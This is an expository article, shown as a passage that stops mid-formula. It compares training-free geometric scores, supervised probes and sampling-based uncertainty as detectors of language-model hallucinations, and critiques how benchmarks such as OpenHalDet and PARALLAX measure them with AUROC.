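# Training-free geometric scores, supervised probes and sampling-based uncertainty compared as hallucination detectors

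## The three kinds of detector and the measure that ranks them

Hallucination detection estimates how likely it is that a language model's answer is false or unsupported by its source text. Language models produce such answers in the same fluent prose as correct ones, so the wording gives a reader little help in telling them apart. Some detection systems check the answer against a database or the web. Others use only the model's text, the probabilities it computed or its internal activity to give each answer a score, where a higher score means that a hallucination is more likely. An operator can then withhold a high-scoring answer, look it up or attach a warning.

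Detectors that work from the model alone come in three main kinds. A *training-free geometric score* summarizes the model's internal activity with a fixed formula. A *supervised probe* is a small classifier trained on that activity, using answers already labelled right or wrong. *Sampling-based uncertainty* measures how much the model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question several times.

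A "training-free" score has no fitted weights, but some training-free scores take more compute than others because they need the model to generate several answers to each question. EigenScore, a well-known geometric score, needs several sampled answers (ten in the original version), while the LLM-Check hidden score needs one. A score that needs only one answer is called "single-pass", which *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) defines as requiring no model run beyond the ordinary generation of that answer.

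### Hidden states, layers and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2-7B, a small open model used in many of the studies). At each layer the model computes a vector for every token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer. Each layer takes the hidden state from the layer before and adds one contribution from the tokens up to that point, through the attention mechanism, and another that depends on the token's own vector. Because attention carries information forward along the text, the hidden state of an answer's last token can reflect the whole question and the whole answer, which is why so many detectors use it.

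The model uses the output of its top layer to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same question gets the same answer every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the answers vary, and a setting called temperature controls by how much. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

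The token probabilities already provide a detector at almost no cost. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a question $x$, *perplexity* is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big).$$

A high perplexity means that the model assigned low probability to the words of its own answer. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the exponential, which changes the values but not the order of the answers. Perplexity mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. It is still the baseline for all three kinds of detector, and it is harder to beat than this flaw suggests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity averaged 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy and EigenScore, which both need extra sampled answers, averaged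 about 0.62.

### Sampling-based uncertainty

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in its best-known form in 2024, measures disagreement in meaning and ignores disagreement in wording. The procedure starts by sampling $N$ answers to the question, usually ten. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, and a second language model, often one built for recognizing entailment, makes that judgement. With $n_k$ answers in group $k$, the score is the entropy of the groups:

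$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{n_k}{N}.$$

This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers, so it works on a closed commercial model. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia five times: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The groups have 3, 1 and 1 members, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

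$$H=0.6\times0.511+2\times(0.2\times1.609)\approx0.95\ \text{nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The entropy would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and $\ln 5\approx1.61$ if all five had different meanings. Counting exact strings would overstate the uncertainty here, giving 1.61 because all five wordings differ.

The score applies to the question, not to any one answer. If the system happens to display "Canberra", the user sees a correct answer with a score of 0.95, the same score "Sydney" would have had.

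Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The procedure put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. A more serious limit is that the detector misses errors the model repeats. If all five samples name Sydney, the entropy is zero and the detector does not flag the answer. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect "confabulations", which they define as arbitrary errors that change with the random seed, and they leave consistently learned falsehoods to other methods.

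### Training-free geometric scores

EigenScore keeps the repeated sampling but drops the entailment model. Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, sample $K=10$ answers and represent each one by the hidden state of its last token in the model's middle layer. These vectors, each with $d$ entries, become the columns of a matrix $Z$, and the score is

$$E=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I_K)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i,\qquad \Sigma=Z^{\top}J_dZ.$$

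Here $J_d$ centers each vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, $I_K$ is the identity matrix, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma+\alpha I_K$. The small constant $\alpha=0.001$ keeps the determinant above zero.

If all ten vectors are identical, $\Sigma$ has only one eigenvalue above zero. Adding $\alpha$ raises the other nine to 0.001, so each contributes $\ln 0.001\approx-6.9$ to the sum and the score is very low. As the answers become more different in meaning, more of the eigenvalues grow and the score rises. Chen and colleagues point out that for normally distributed vectors the log-determinant equals the entropy of the distribution, up to constants. EigenScore is therefore closely related to semantic entropy, but it uses the distance between vectors instead of the entailment test.

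The EigenScore results in Li and colleagues' benchmark are for a variant of the method. They compute the score from five answers, average the hidden states over the tokens of each answer, and by default use the last layer instead of the middle one.

*Effective rank* starts from the same kind of matrix. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, take its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the set of vectors extends in each of several perpendicular directions, rescale them to sum to one, and compute

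$$r=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The result represents an effective number of distinct meanings. Ten identical vectors give 1, and ten perpendicular vectors of equal length give 10. Singular values in the ratio 3:1:1 have the same entropy as the Canberra example, 0.95, and give an effective rank of about 2.6. Effective rank requires no training, but like EigenScore it needs several sampled answers.

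The LLM-Check hidden score needs only one. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, take the $m$ tokens of the prompt and a single answer together, put their hidden states at one layer into a matrix $H$ with one column per token, and compute

$$\mathrm{HS}=\frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^{\top}H)=\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are now the singular values of $H$. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, interpret this as the log of the volume that the token vectors span. A larger volume means a more diffuse representation, and the method treats that as a sign of hallucination.

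The hidden score and EigenScore have almost the same formula, but their matrices have different columns and they rely on different assumptions. EigenScore relies on the familiar idea that a model which lacks the answer will give varying answers. The hidden score requires that a single false text spreads a model's hidden states more widely than a single true one does. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that models often produce the correct version in some of their samples, so the relevant knowledge is present and should leave a trace when the model processes a falsehood. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the trace is a larger volume, which only experiments can settle.

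Because the hidden score needs only a finished text, an operator can score a closed model's output by running it through an open model and using the open model's hidden states.

A "training-free" score can still depend on labelled data, because someone has to choose which layer to use. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) describe a recent single-pass score in *D-Score* that counts large singular values. They use validation data to choose the layer, the cut-off for "large" and the decision threshold.

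### Supervised probes, and a hybrid

A probe replaces the fixed formula with learned weights. In its simplest form, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline, it takes one hidden state $u$ at a chosen layer and token position and computes

$$\hat p=\sigma(w^{\top}u),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not a singular value. The weight vector $w$ has one entry for each entry of $u$. Researchers collect a few hundred or a few thousand answers, label each one right or wrong, and fit $w$ so that $\hat p$ is high for the wrong answers and low for the right ones. The language model stays unchanged. Scoring a new answer then takes one dot product between $w$ and a hidden state the model has already computed.

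Azaria and Mitchell introduced a larger probe, SAPLMA, in 2023. It is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a held-out topic. Testing on a new topic is useful because a probe may learn features that separate true from false statements only in its training set.

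The *semantic entropy probe* (SEP) combines a probe with sampling. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) start with questions that have no correctness labels. For each question, they generate one ordinary answer and store a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers at high temperature, compute the semantic entropy, and label the question "high" or "low", using the threshold that minimizes the squared variation within the two groups. They fit a logistic probe to predict this label from the stored hidden state. All the sampling happens during training. In use, the SEP needs only one answer, or none if it uses the hidden state of the question's last token.

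They trained the probe on semantic entropy because it is a property of the model itself, and so should be easier to find in the hidden states than truth, which depends on the outside world. One of their experiments suggests that the probe tracks uncertainty. They took trivia questions and added a passage containing the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data had included no such passages. Like semantic entropy, however, a SEP misses falsehoods that the model repeats every time, because its training data labels them as low-entropy.

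The "SEP" in Li and colleagues' benchmark is a logistic probe fitted to labels of correct and hallucinated answers. By Kossen and colleagues' definition, it is an ordinary supervised probe and not an SEP, so its results are weak evidence about training on entropy.

| Detector | What it takes as input | Answers per question in use | What someone must fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 1 | Nothing |
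| Semantic entropy (discrete) | Text of the answers | Several, often 5 or 10 | Nothing |
| EigenScore | One hidden-state vector per answer | Several | Nothing |
| Effective rank | One or more hidden-state vectors per answer | Several | Nothing |
| LLM-Check hidden score | Hidden states of all tokens | 1 | Nothing |
| Supervised probe | Hidden state of one answer | 1 | Weights, on right/wrong labels |
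| SEP | Hidden state of one answer, or of the question | 1 or 0 | Weights, on high/low semantic entropy |

### AUROC, and what it leaves out

Perplexities, log-determinants and probabilities are on different scales, so most studies compare them using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

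For example, a detector might give three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three right ones, which makes six pairs in the correct order. The wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than the right answers at 0.3 and 0.2, but not the one at 0.6, which adds two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

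If the experimenter had taken *low* scores as the warning sign, the same six numbers would have given an AUROC of 1/9. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore suggests a useful score with its sign reversed. The choice of which end of the scale counts as a warning is called the score's *orientation*. In an honest test, the experimenter makes this choice before anyone looks at the test labels.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure *calibration*. If a detector is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are wrong. Dividing the six scores above by ten leaves the AUROC at 8/9, but the top score becomes 0.09, which would no longer look like a warning. EigenScore can be negative, so it isn't a probability. A probe's output looks like a probability but may be poorly calibrated, especially on unfamiliar questions. In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for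 LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore treat calibration as a separate step after scoring.

AUROC also averages over every possible *threshold*, so it doesn't determine which one to use. In the example, flagging everything above 0.65 catches two of the three wrong answers with no false alarms, while flagging everything above 0.35 catches all three but raises one false alarm. The better choice depends on how serious a missed error is.

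The averaging in AUROC can hide large differences. Sriramanan and colleagues tested a score related to the hidden score, but computed from the model's attention patterns, on a set of passages with human annotations. It reached an AUROC of 0.723 with Llama-2-7B and 0.717 with Vicuna-7B, another open model. But at a threshold that raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct passages, it caught 15% of the hallucinations with Llama-2-7B and 25% with Vicuna-7B.

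When errors are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false. Suppose 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong. A detector that catches 25% of the wrong answers and falsely flags 5% of the right ones raises about 60 flags, of which only 12 or 13 are correct. Its AUROC is the same whether one answer in twenty is wrong or one in two. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues also report the accuracy of the answers that remain after the system refuses the highest-scoring questions, averaged over many thresholds. This measure depends on how often the model errs and is closer to what a user of the filtered system would notice.

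## Setting up a fair comparison

Two studies can test the same detectors on the same model and still disagree about which detector is better. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and reports an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy and 0.79 for perplexity. Li and colleagues used the same model and dataset but report 0.71 for semantic entropy and 0.91 for perplexity. Both studies used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were wrong, so the reversal must come from the rest of the set-up: the prompts, the number of samples, the handling of refusals or the code for each method.

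Readers of such a comparison need to know who wrote the answers, who labelled them, how the researchers split the data, how they chose a layer and an orientation for each score, and how closely their code follows the original methods. Two large benchmarks from 2026 differ on these points.

OpenHalDet, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets. Eight datasets test question answering, and the others cover answers based on retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. The four main models are Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.3-70B ran on seven datasets. Each model generates one main answer per question, then five more at temperature 1.0. All the detectors use the same stored answers, token probabilities and hidden states, so a gap between two detectors can't be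 due to one having easier answers to score.

The benchmark *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) lists 22 methods, 12 models and six datasets, but it runs all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. It runs four methods on the other 11 models, using two datasets. One of the 22 methods is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own DRIFT, a logistic probe that takes the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. They say they fixed its settings before opening the test data for RAGTruth and HaluBench, the two datasets they give the most weight.

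### Who wrote the answers

In use, a detector scores answers that the model has just written. A test that copies this needs fresh labels for every new model, which is expensive. RAGTruth, for example, contains human-labelled answers based on supplied documents, but none by Llama-3-8B. For the experiments in *ReDeEP* (2024), three annotators with graduate-level qualifications labelled that model's answers by hand.

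Many researchers avoid this by using a paired-example test, in which the dataset supplies a correct and an incorrect answer to each question and the model only reads them. This test can't provide a fair comparison with sampling-based uncertainty. Semantic entropy and EigenScore depend on the question and not on the supplied answer, so both answers in a pair get the same score. Over complete pairs, the AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, however good the method is.

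It can also make other detectors look much better than they are, because the two answers often have different authors. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the incorrect answers and a filtering step selected among them. *HaluEval* (2023) describes the selected answers as highly similar to the true ones, but says their quality depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions. If the wrong answers have a recognizable style, a detector can score well by recognizing that style.

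Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control to measure this. It represents each answer as a TF-IDF vector, which is a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight, and computes

$$s=\cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\,\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. The control never touches the language model. It reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite common misconceptions. They flag any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's as a likely product of the way the dataset was built.

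The control's AUROC is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the control scores a single answer. The published formula compares the two answers in a pair with each other, so it yields only one number per pair. If the code instead compares each answer with the reference, the control has information that no real detector has. A detector that matches the control's AUROC also doesn't necessarily rely on the same cue. The supervised probe SAPLMA scores only 0.54 on HaluEval, so not every probe picks up the cue.

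A rerun of DRIFT is better evidence. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prewritten answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions. Its advantage over chance fell from 0.46 to 0.12, so most of the original result depended on the prewritten text. The main results table still gives 0.96 as the best "artifact-free" score on HaluEval, even though that score is within 0.02 of the control.

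HaluBench has a similar problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat it as a dataset of freely generated answers, and their best result, 0.91 for both DRIFT and SAPLMA, comes from it. But *Token-Guard* (2026) lists HaluEval and RAGTruth among HaluBench's component datasets, so at least some of its answers are older text by other models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also give two values for the text control on HaluBench, about 0.50 in a diagram and 0.77 in the main results table. With the second value, the probes still beat the control, but by 0.14 instead of 0.41.

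When a test set pools answers from several models, a detector can use the identity of the model that wrote each answer as a cue. *RAGTruth* (2024) describes a collection in which six models answered each prompt and two annotators labelled every answer, agreeing on 91.8% of them. On the question-answering part, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers, 8.1% of GPT-3.5's, 32.4% of Llama-2-70B's, about 40% of Llama-2-13B's and Mistral-7B's, and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. A detector that only recognized the model and scored each answer with that model's error rate would reach an AUROC of about 0.72 on these answers.

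Li and colleagues avoid the problem by taking only the prompts from RAGTruth and having the tested model write new answers. The two benchmarks' "RAGTruth" results therefore come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

### How the answers get their labels

After a model writes its own answers, researchers have to decide which are wrong. For years they usually used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, computes what share of each text that sequence makes up, and combines the two shares into a score from 0 to 1. Researchers commonly label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

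Labeling answers by their word overlap with a reference can go wrong when the reference is short. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", the one shared word is all of the reference but only one seventh of the answer. The score is 0.25, and the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model writes "1 October 1989", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the wrong answer is labeled correct.

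The first kind of mistake, where ROUGE marks a correct answer wrong, becomes more likely as the model puts more words around the answer. A detector whose scores rise with answer length will then agree with the labels for a reason unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

The experiments in *The Illusion of Progress* measured how much this matters. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD (a reading-comprehension set, here without its passages) and NQ-Open, which contains 3,610 real Google queries. Each model wrote one main answer at temperature 0.1 and ten samples at temperature 1.0. The researchers then computed the AUROC of each detector twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The scores stayed the same and only the labels changed. These are the results on NQ-Open:

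| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| LLM-Check hidden score | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |

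(Length-normalized entropy averages the model's uncertainty per token over the sampled answers.)

With Mistral, EigenScore falls from 0.873 to 0.669 and loses more than half of its advantage over chance. Semantic entropy falls about half as much, from 0.836 to 0.729, and moves from fourth place to first. Effective rank comes first with ROUGE labels, so researchers who used them would have recommended it.

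The study reports a 30.4% drop in EigenScore, but that is the difference divided by the lower score. Measured from the starting score, the drop is 23%. The same correction reduces the reported drop for perplexity from 45.9% to 31%.

Examples in the prompt reduce the problem. Mistral's average EigenScore result across the three datasets fell from 0.817 to 0.656 under the new labels when the prompt had no examples, but from 0.760 to 0.694 when it included five sample questions with short answers. This is probably because the model copied the short format, so its answers had fewer extra words to lower their ROUGE scores. Simple statistics of answer length, such as the mean and standard deviation, matched or beat semantic entropy in some of the study's comparisons.

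A model judge also makes mistakes. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of those from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, so about a quarter of the answers the judge marked as hallucinated were correct. (One passage of the paper wrongly credits ROUGE with high precision.) The researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't measure how accurate either method is on ordinary answers.

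Random labelling errors have a predictable effect. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, $b$ the share of answers labelled right that are in fact wrong, and $A$ the AUROC a detector would have with perfect labels. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, the measured AUROC is

$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(a-b)(A-0.5).$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. But errors that correlate with answer length, as ROUGE's do, can raise one detector's AUROC and lower another's.

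A fair comparison also needs a rule for refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues drop such answers before computing anything. Dropping them suits the purpose better because a refusal makes no false claim. Counting them as hallucinations rewards a detector that only recognizes refusals, and it makes perplexity perform worse as a detector if the model refuses with a stock phrase that it finds highly probable. That may partly explain why perplexity does so much better on TriviaQA in OpenHalDet.

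### Training data, test data and the size of the test

A supervised probe needs labelled answers for training and different ones for testing. Li and colleagues use 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use 80% for training and 20% for testing. Both papers keep the share of wrong answers the same in each part.

When a dataset has several answers per question, all the answers to one question should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise, half of the test questions also appear in the probe's training data. RAGTruth's official split appears to keep them together, since its test part has between 141 and 149 question-answering responses from each of the six models, as expected if the six answers to a question stay together. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use TruthfulQA with 817 correct and 817 incorrect reference answers, and they mention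 balancing by label but not grouping by question.

Leaks like this usually raise scores, but in one situation they lower them, and PARALLAX may contain an example. One of its methods measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled completions and passes the measurements to a logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA labels. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA is 0.27. A leak would account for this score. If the variation depends only on the question, the two answers to a question have identical features and opposite labels, so a probe that has memorized one of them will get the other wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead explain that models repeat popular myths confidently, so low variation marks the wrong answers, but the probe should have learned that relationship in training.

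Small test sets also make detectors hard to compare. OpenHalDet's test split for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, has 33 answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity scores 0.53 on this split (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.77) and SAPLMA scores 0.78 (0.56 to 0.94). The intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.77, which covers most of the range in which detectors differ.

Some small test sets are harder to spot. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, has 996 test answers with Llama-3.2-3B. With Qwen3-8B, however, every AUROC in the published table is a multiple of 1/128. With ties counting as half, this suggests only 64 or 128 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which could mean as few as eight of each.

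HotpotQA's few answers count as much in the question-answering average as the thousands in TriviaQA. For Qwen3-8B, SAPLMA averages 0.809 over the eight datasets and MIND, another classifier on hidden states, averages 0.754. Without HotpotQA the averages are 0.788 and 0.779, so this one small test set produced most of the gap.

### Choosing a layer and an orientation

Hidden-state methods have to take their vectors from some layer, and the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fitted DRIFT to single layers of Llama-3.3-70B. On HaluBench, its AUROC rose from 0.741 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.898 at 85%. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.611 to a peak of 0.718 at 80%.

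An experimenter who tries every layer on the test data and reports the best one will overstate how well that method works. The comparison is even worse if the rival methods run at a default layer. Choosing the layer on validation data, or fixing it in advance, avoids this problem if it is done the same way for every method. Li and colleagues use the last layer by default for most probes and for EigenScore. This treats the methods alike in one sense, but it may put EigenScore at a disadvantage because it was designed for the middle layer.

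Choosing a score's orientation on the test set inflates AUROC when the test set is small, even though there are only two options. In describing their confidence intervals, Li and colleagues write that they "fix the score orientation on the full test set", using the same rule as in the main evaluation. This fits their detailed tables, where none of the more than 1,000 AUROCs is below 0.50, although many are for detectors that barely work. Without flipping, useless detectors would fall below 0.50 about half the time.

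In effect the procedure reports whichever is larger, $A$ or $1-A$. Consider a score that has no relation to the truth, tested on $m$ wrong and $n$ right answers. Its AUROC varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

Flipping turns every result below 0.5 into one equally far above it. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, so the reported AUROC averages

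$$0.5+0.8\,\sigma.$$

With 10 wrong and 10 right answers, $\sigma$ is 0.132 and the useless score averages about 0.61. With 200 of each, $\sigma$ is 0.029 and the average is about 0.52. The published HumanEval figures for Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with a test set of 10 answers of one kind and 23 of the other, on which a useless score would average 0.59.

The flip barely affects strong detectors, because a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 almost never scores below 0.5 by chance. But it narrows the gap between weak detectors and useless ones. With 10 answers of each kind, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.55 and a useless one both average about 0.61 after the flip. The confidence intervals don't reflect this, because Li and colleagues computed them after choosing the orientation.

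Flipping also hides a failure that would matter in use. Hussain and Kantarcioglu left their scores unflipped, and HalluShift, which measures how far the hidden state turns between two layers, has an AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench. OpenHalDet's rule would have turned this into 0.69, but an operator who installed HalluShift as published would have flagged mostly correct answers. The operator could reverse the score after seeing some labelled answers, but the detector would then have used labels, and anyone reporting the test should say so. Choosing the score's direction on training data avoids both problems. OpenHalDet's code does this for HaloScope, a classifier on hidden states, and for CCS, whose training objective does not determine the score's direction.

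### What a method's name refers to

Benchmark authors usually rewrite other people's methods to fit their own software, and the changes can decide the outcome. The most important changes are in how the methods use labels. MIND and HaloScope were both introduced as ways to train a detector without correctness labels. Li and colleagues list MIND as "Unsupervised" in their summary of methods, but their implementation notes describe a classifier trained on answers labelled correct or hallucinated. They explain that MIND's original way of making training labels is tied to its original setting. For HaloScope, they use correctness labels to choose the number of dimensions, the direction and the threshold. Their "SEP" also learns from correctness labels.

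PARALLAX has versions of the same methods that stay closer to the label-free idea. Both benchmarks ran Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, so their results can stand side by side:

| Detector | Fitting in OpenHalDet | AUROC | Fitting in PARALLAX | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Correctness labels | 0.83 | Labels derived from entropy | 0.53 |
| SEP | Correctness labels | 0.78 | Semantic entropy | 0.52 |
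| SAPLMA | Correctness labels | 0.81 | Correctness labels | 0.75 |
| HaloScope | Own labels, tuned with correctness labels | 0.54 | No correctness labels | 0.51 |
| EigenScore | None | 0.59 | None | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | None | 0.66 | None | 0.51 |

The two largest gaps, 0.30 and 0.26, are for MIND and SEP, the two methods that OpenHalDet trained on correctness labels and PARALLAX did not. The labels may explain part of these gaps, but OpenHalDet also scores the model's own answers, while PARALLAX scores prewritten ones. Perplexity needs no training and still differs by 0.15, so the labels probably don't explain the whole gap for MIND and SEP. Even so, OpenHalDet's 0.83 is not evidence that a detector can do well without labels.

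Li and colleagues group detectors by the access they need, so their "white-box" family, which covers everything that uses the model's internal activity, mixes trained probes with formulas that have no fitted weights. The family's average is therefore a poor measure of either. With Llama-3.1-8B, the overall average is 0.69, only slightly above the 0.68 for methods based on token probabilities, but individual white-box methods range from 0.57 for CCS to 0.78 for SAPLMA.

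The two benchmarks can use the same name for different supervised probes. The original SAPLMA was a neural network with three hidden layers. OpenHalDet's version has two hidden layers and by default takes its input from the last layer of the language model. PARALLAX's version is a logistic regression on the last token, at a layer chosen by cross-validation.

Sampling-based methods can be tested fairly only if the samples for a prompt can differ. PARALLAX (Hussain and Kantarcioglu) describes ten "stochastic" samples per prompt, but its reproducibility notes state that all generation used temperature 0, which would make the ten samples identical. EigenScore would then be equal, or nearly so, for every question, and its AUROC would be 0.50. The paper reports 0.50 on four of the six datasets but 0.55 and 0.59 on the other two, so the notes may be wrong or incomplete. Until someone settles this,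 PARALLAX is weak evidence against sampling-based uncertainty. Its tables also conflict on other points. For example, DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the table meant to verify them.

OpenHalDet's semantic entropy raises a different doubt. It uses five samples where the original usually used ten, and a substitute entailment model because the intended one didn't run on the system used. It also weights each sample by its total log-probability, and the description includes no correction for length. This correction matters a great deal for long answers. If two 100-token solutions to a math problem reach different results, with average log-probabilities of −0.20 and −0.25 per token, their totals are −20 and −25, so the first gets a weight of 0.993 and the second 0.007. The entropy is then 0.04 nats, close to zero, although the model gave two conflicting answers.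 Weighting the two answers equally would give 0.69 nats.

This may be why semantic entropy scores only 0.51 on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, while length-normalized entropy, computed from the same samples, scores 0.76. Discrete semantic entropy would avoid the problem. The distortion should be smaller on TriviaQA, where the answers are shorter, but together with the halved number of samples it could explain part of the gap between OpenHalDet's 0.71 and the 0.83 in *The Illusion of Progress*.

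## Results on question answering

A probe trained and tested on the same question-answering dataset usually separates right from wrong answers better than any training-free score. Perplexity comes close on most datasets. On TriviaQA, perplexity and one sampling method match the probes. EigenScore trails the best probes on every dataset in OpenHalDet. It matches semantic entropy there, but two other studies found much better results for semantic entropy than OpenHalDet did, so the match is weak evidence in EigenScore's favor.

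### Averages over eight datasets

Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on eight question-answering datasets. These are the average AUROCs of the main detectors, with what each one needs:

| Detector | Correctness labels | Extra sampled answers | Uses the main answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | No | Yes | 0.820 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | No | Yes | 0.810 |
| "SEP" (here a correctness probe) | Yes | No | Yes | 0.810 |
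| Perplexity | No | No | Yes | 0.760 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | No | Yes | Yes | 0.737 |
| Self-evaluation | No | No | Yes | 0.716 |
| Length-normalized entropy | No | Yes | No | 0.661 |
| Semantic entropy | No | Yes | No | 0.625 |
| EigenScore | No | Yes | No | 0.620 |

PRISM is a supervised probe that uses the model's hidden states on a prompt asking whether the answer is true. Self-evaluation prompts the model to grade its own answer and uses the probability of the verdict "false" as its score.

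The averages of the three leading probes are within 0.01 of each other, too close to favor any one of them. But training on labels doesn't guarantee a good detector. The ICR Probe, a classifier trained on measurements of how hidden states change from layer to layer, averages only 0.607, slightly below EigenScore. HaloScope averages 0.606, but its figures are hard to trust because on six of the eight datasets they are identical, to the last published digit, for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Two separate runs would almost never produce such a match, so one set is probably a copying error.

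SelfCheckGPT-NLI is a sampling method, but it works differently from semantic entropy. It splits the main answer into sentences $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and uses an entailment model to estimate how likely it is that each of the $K$ sampled answers $a_k$ contradicts each sentence. The score is the average for the worst sentence:

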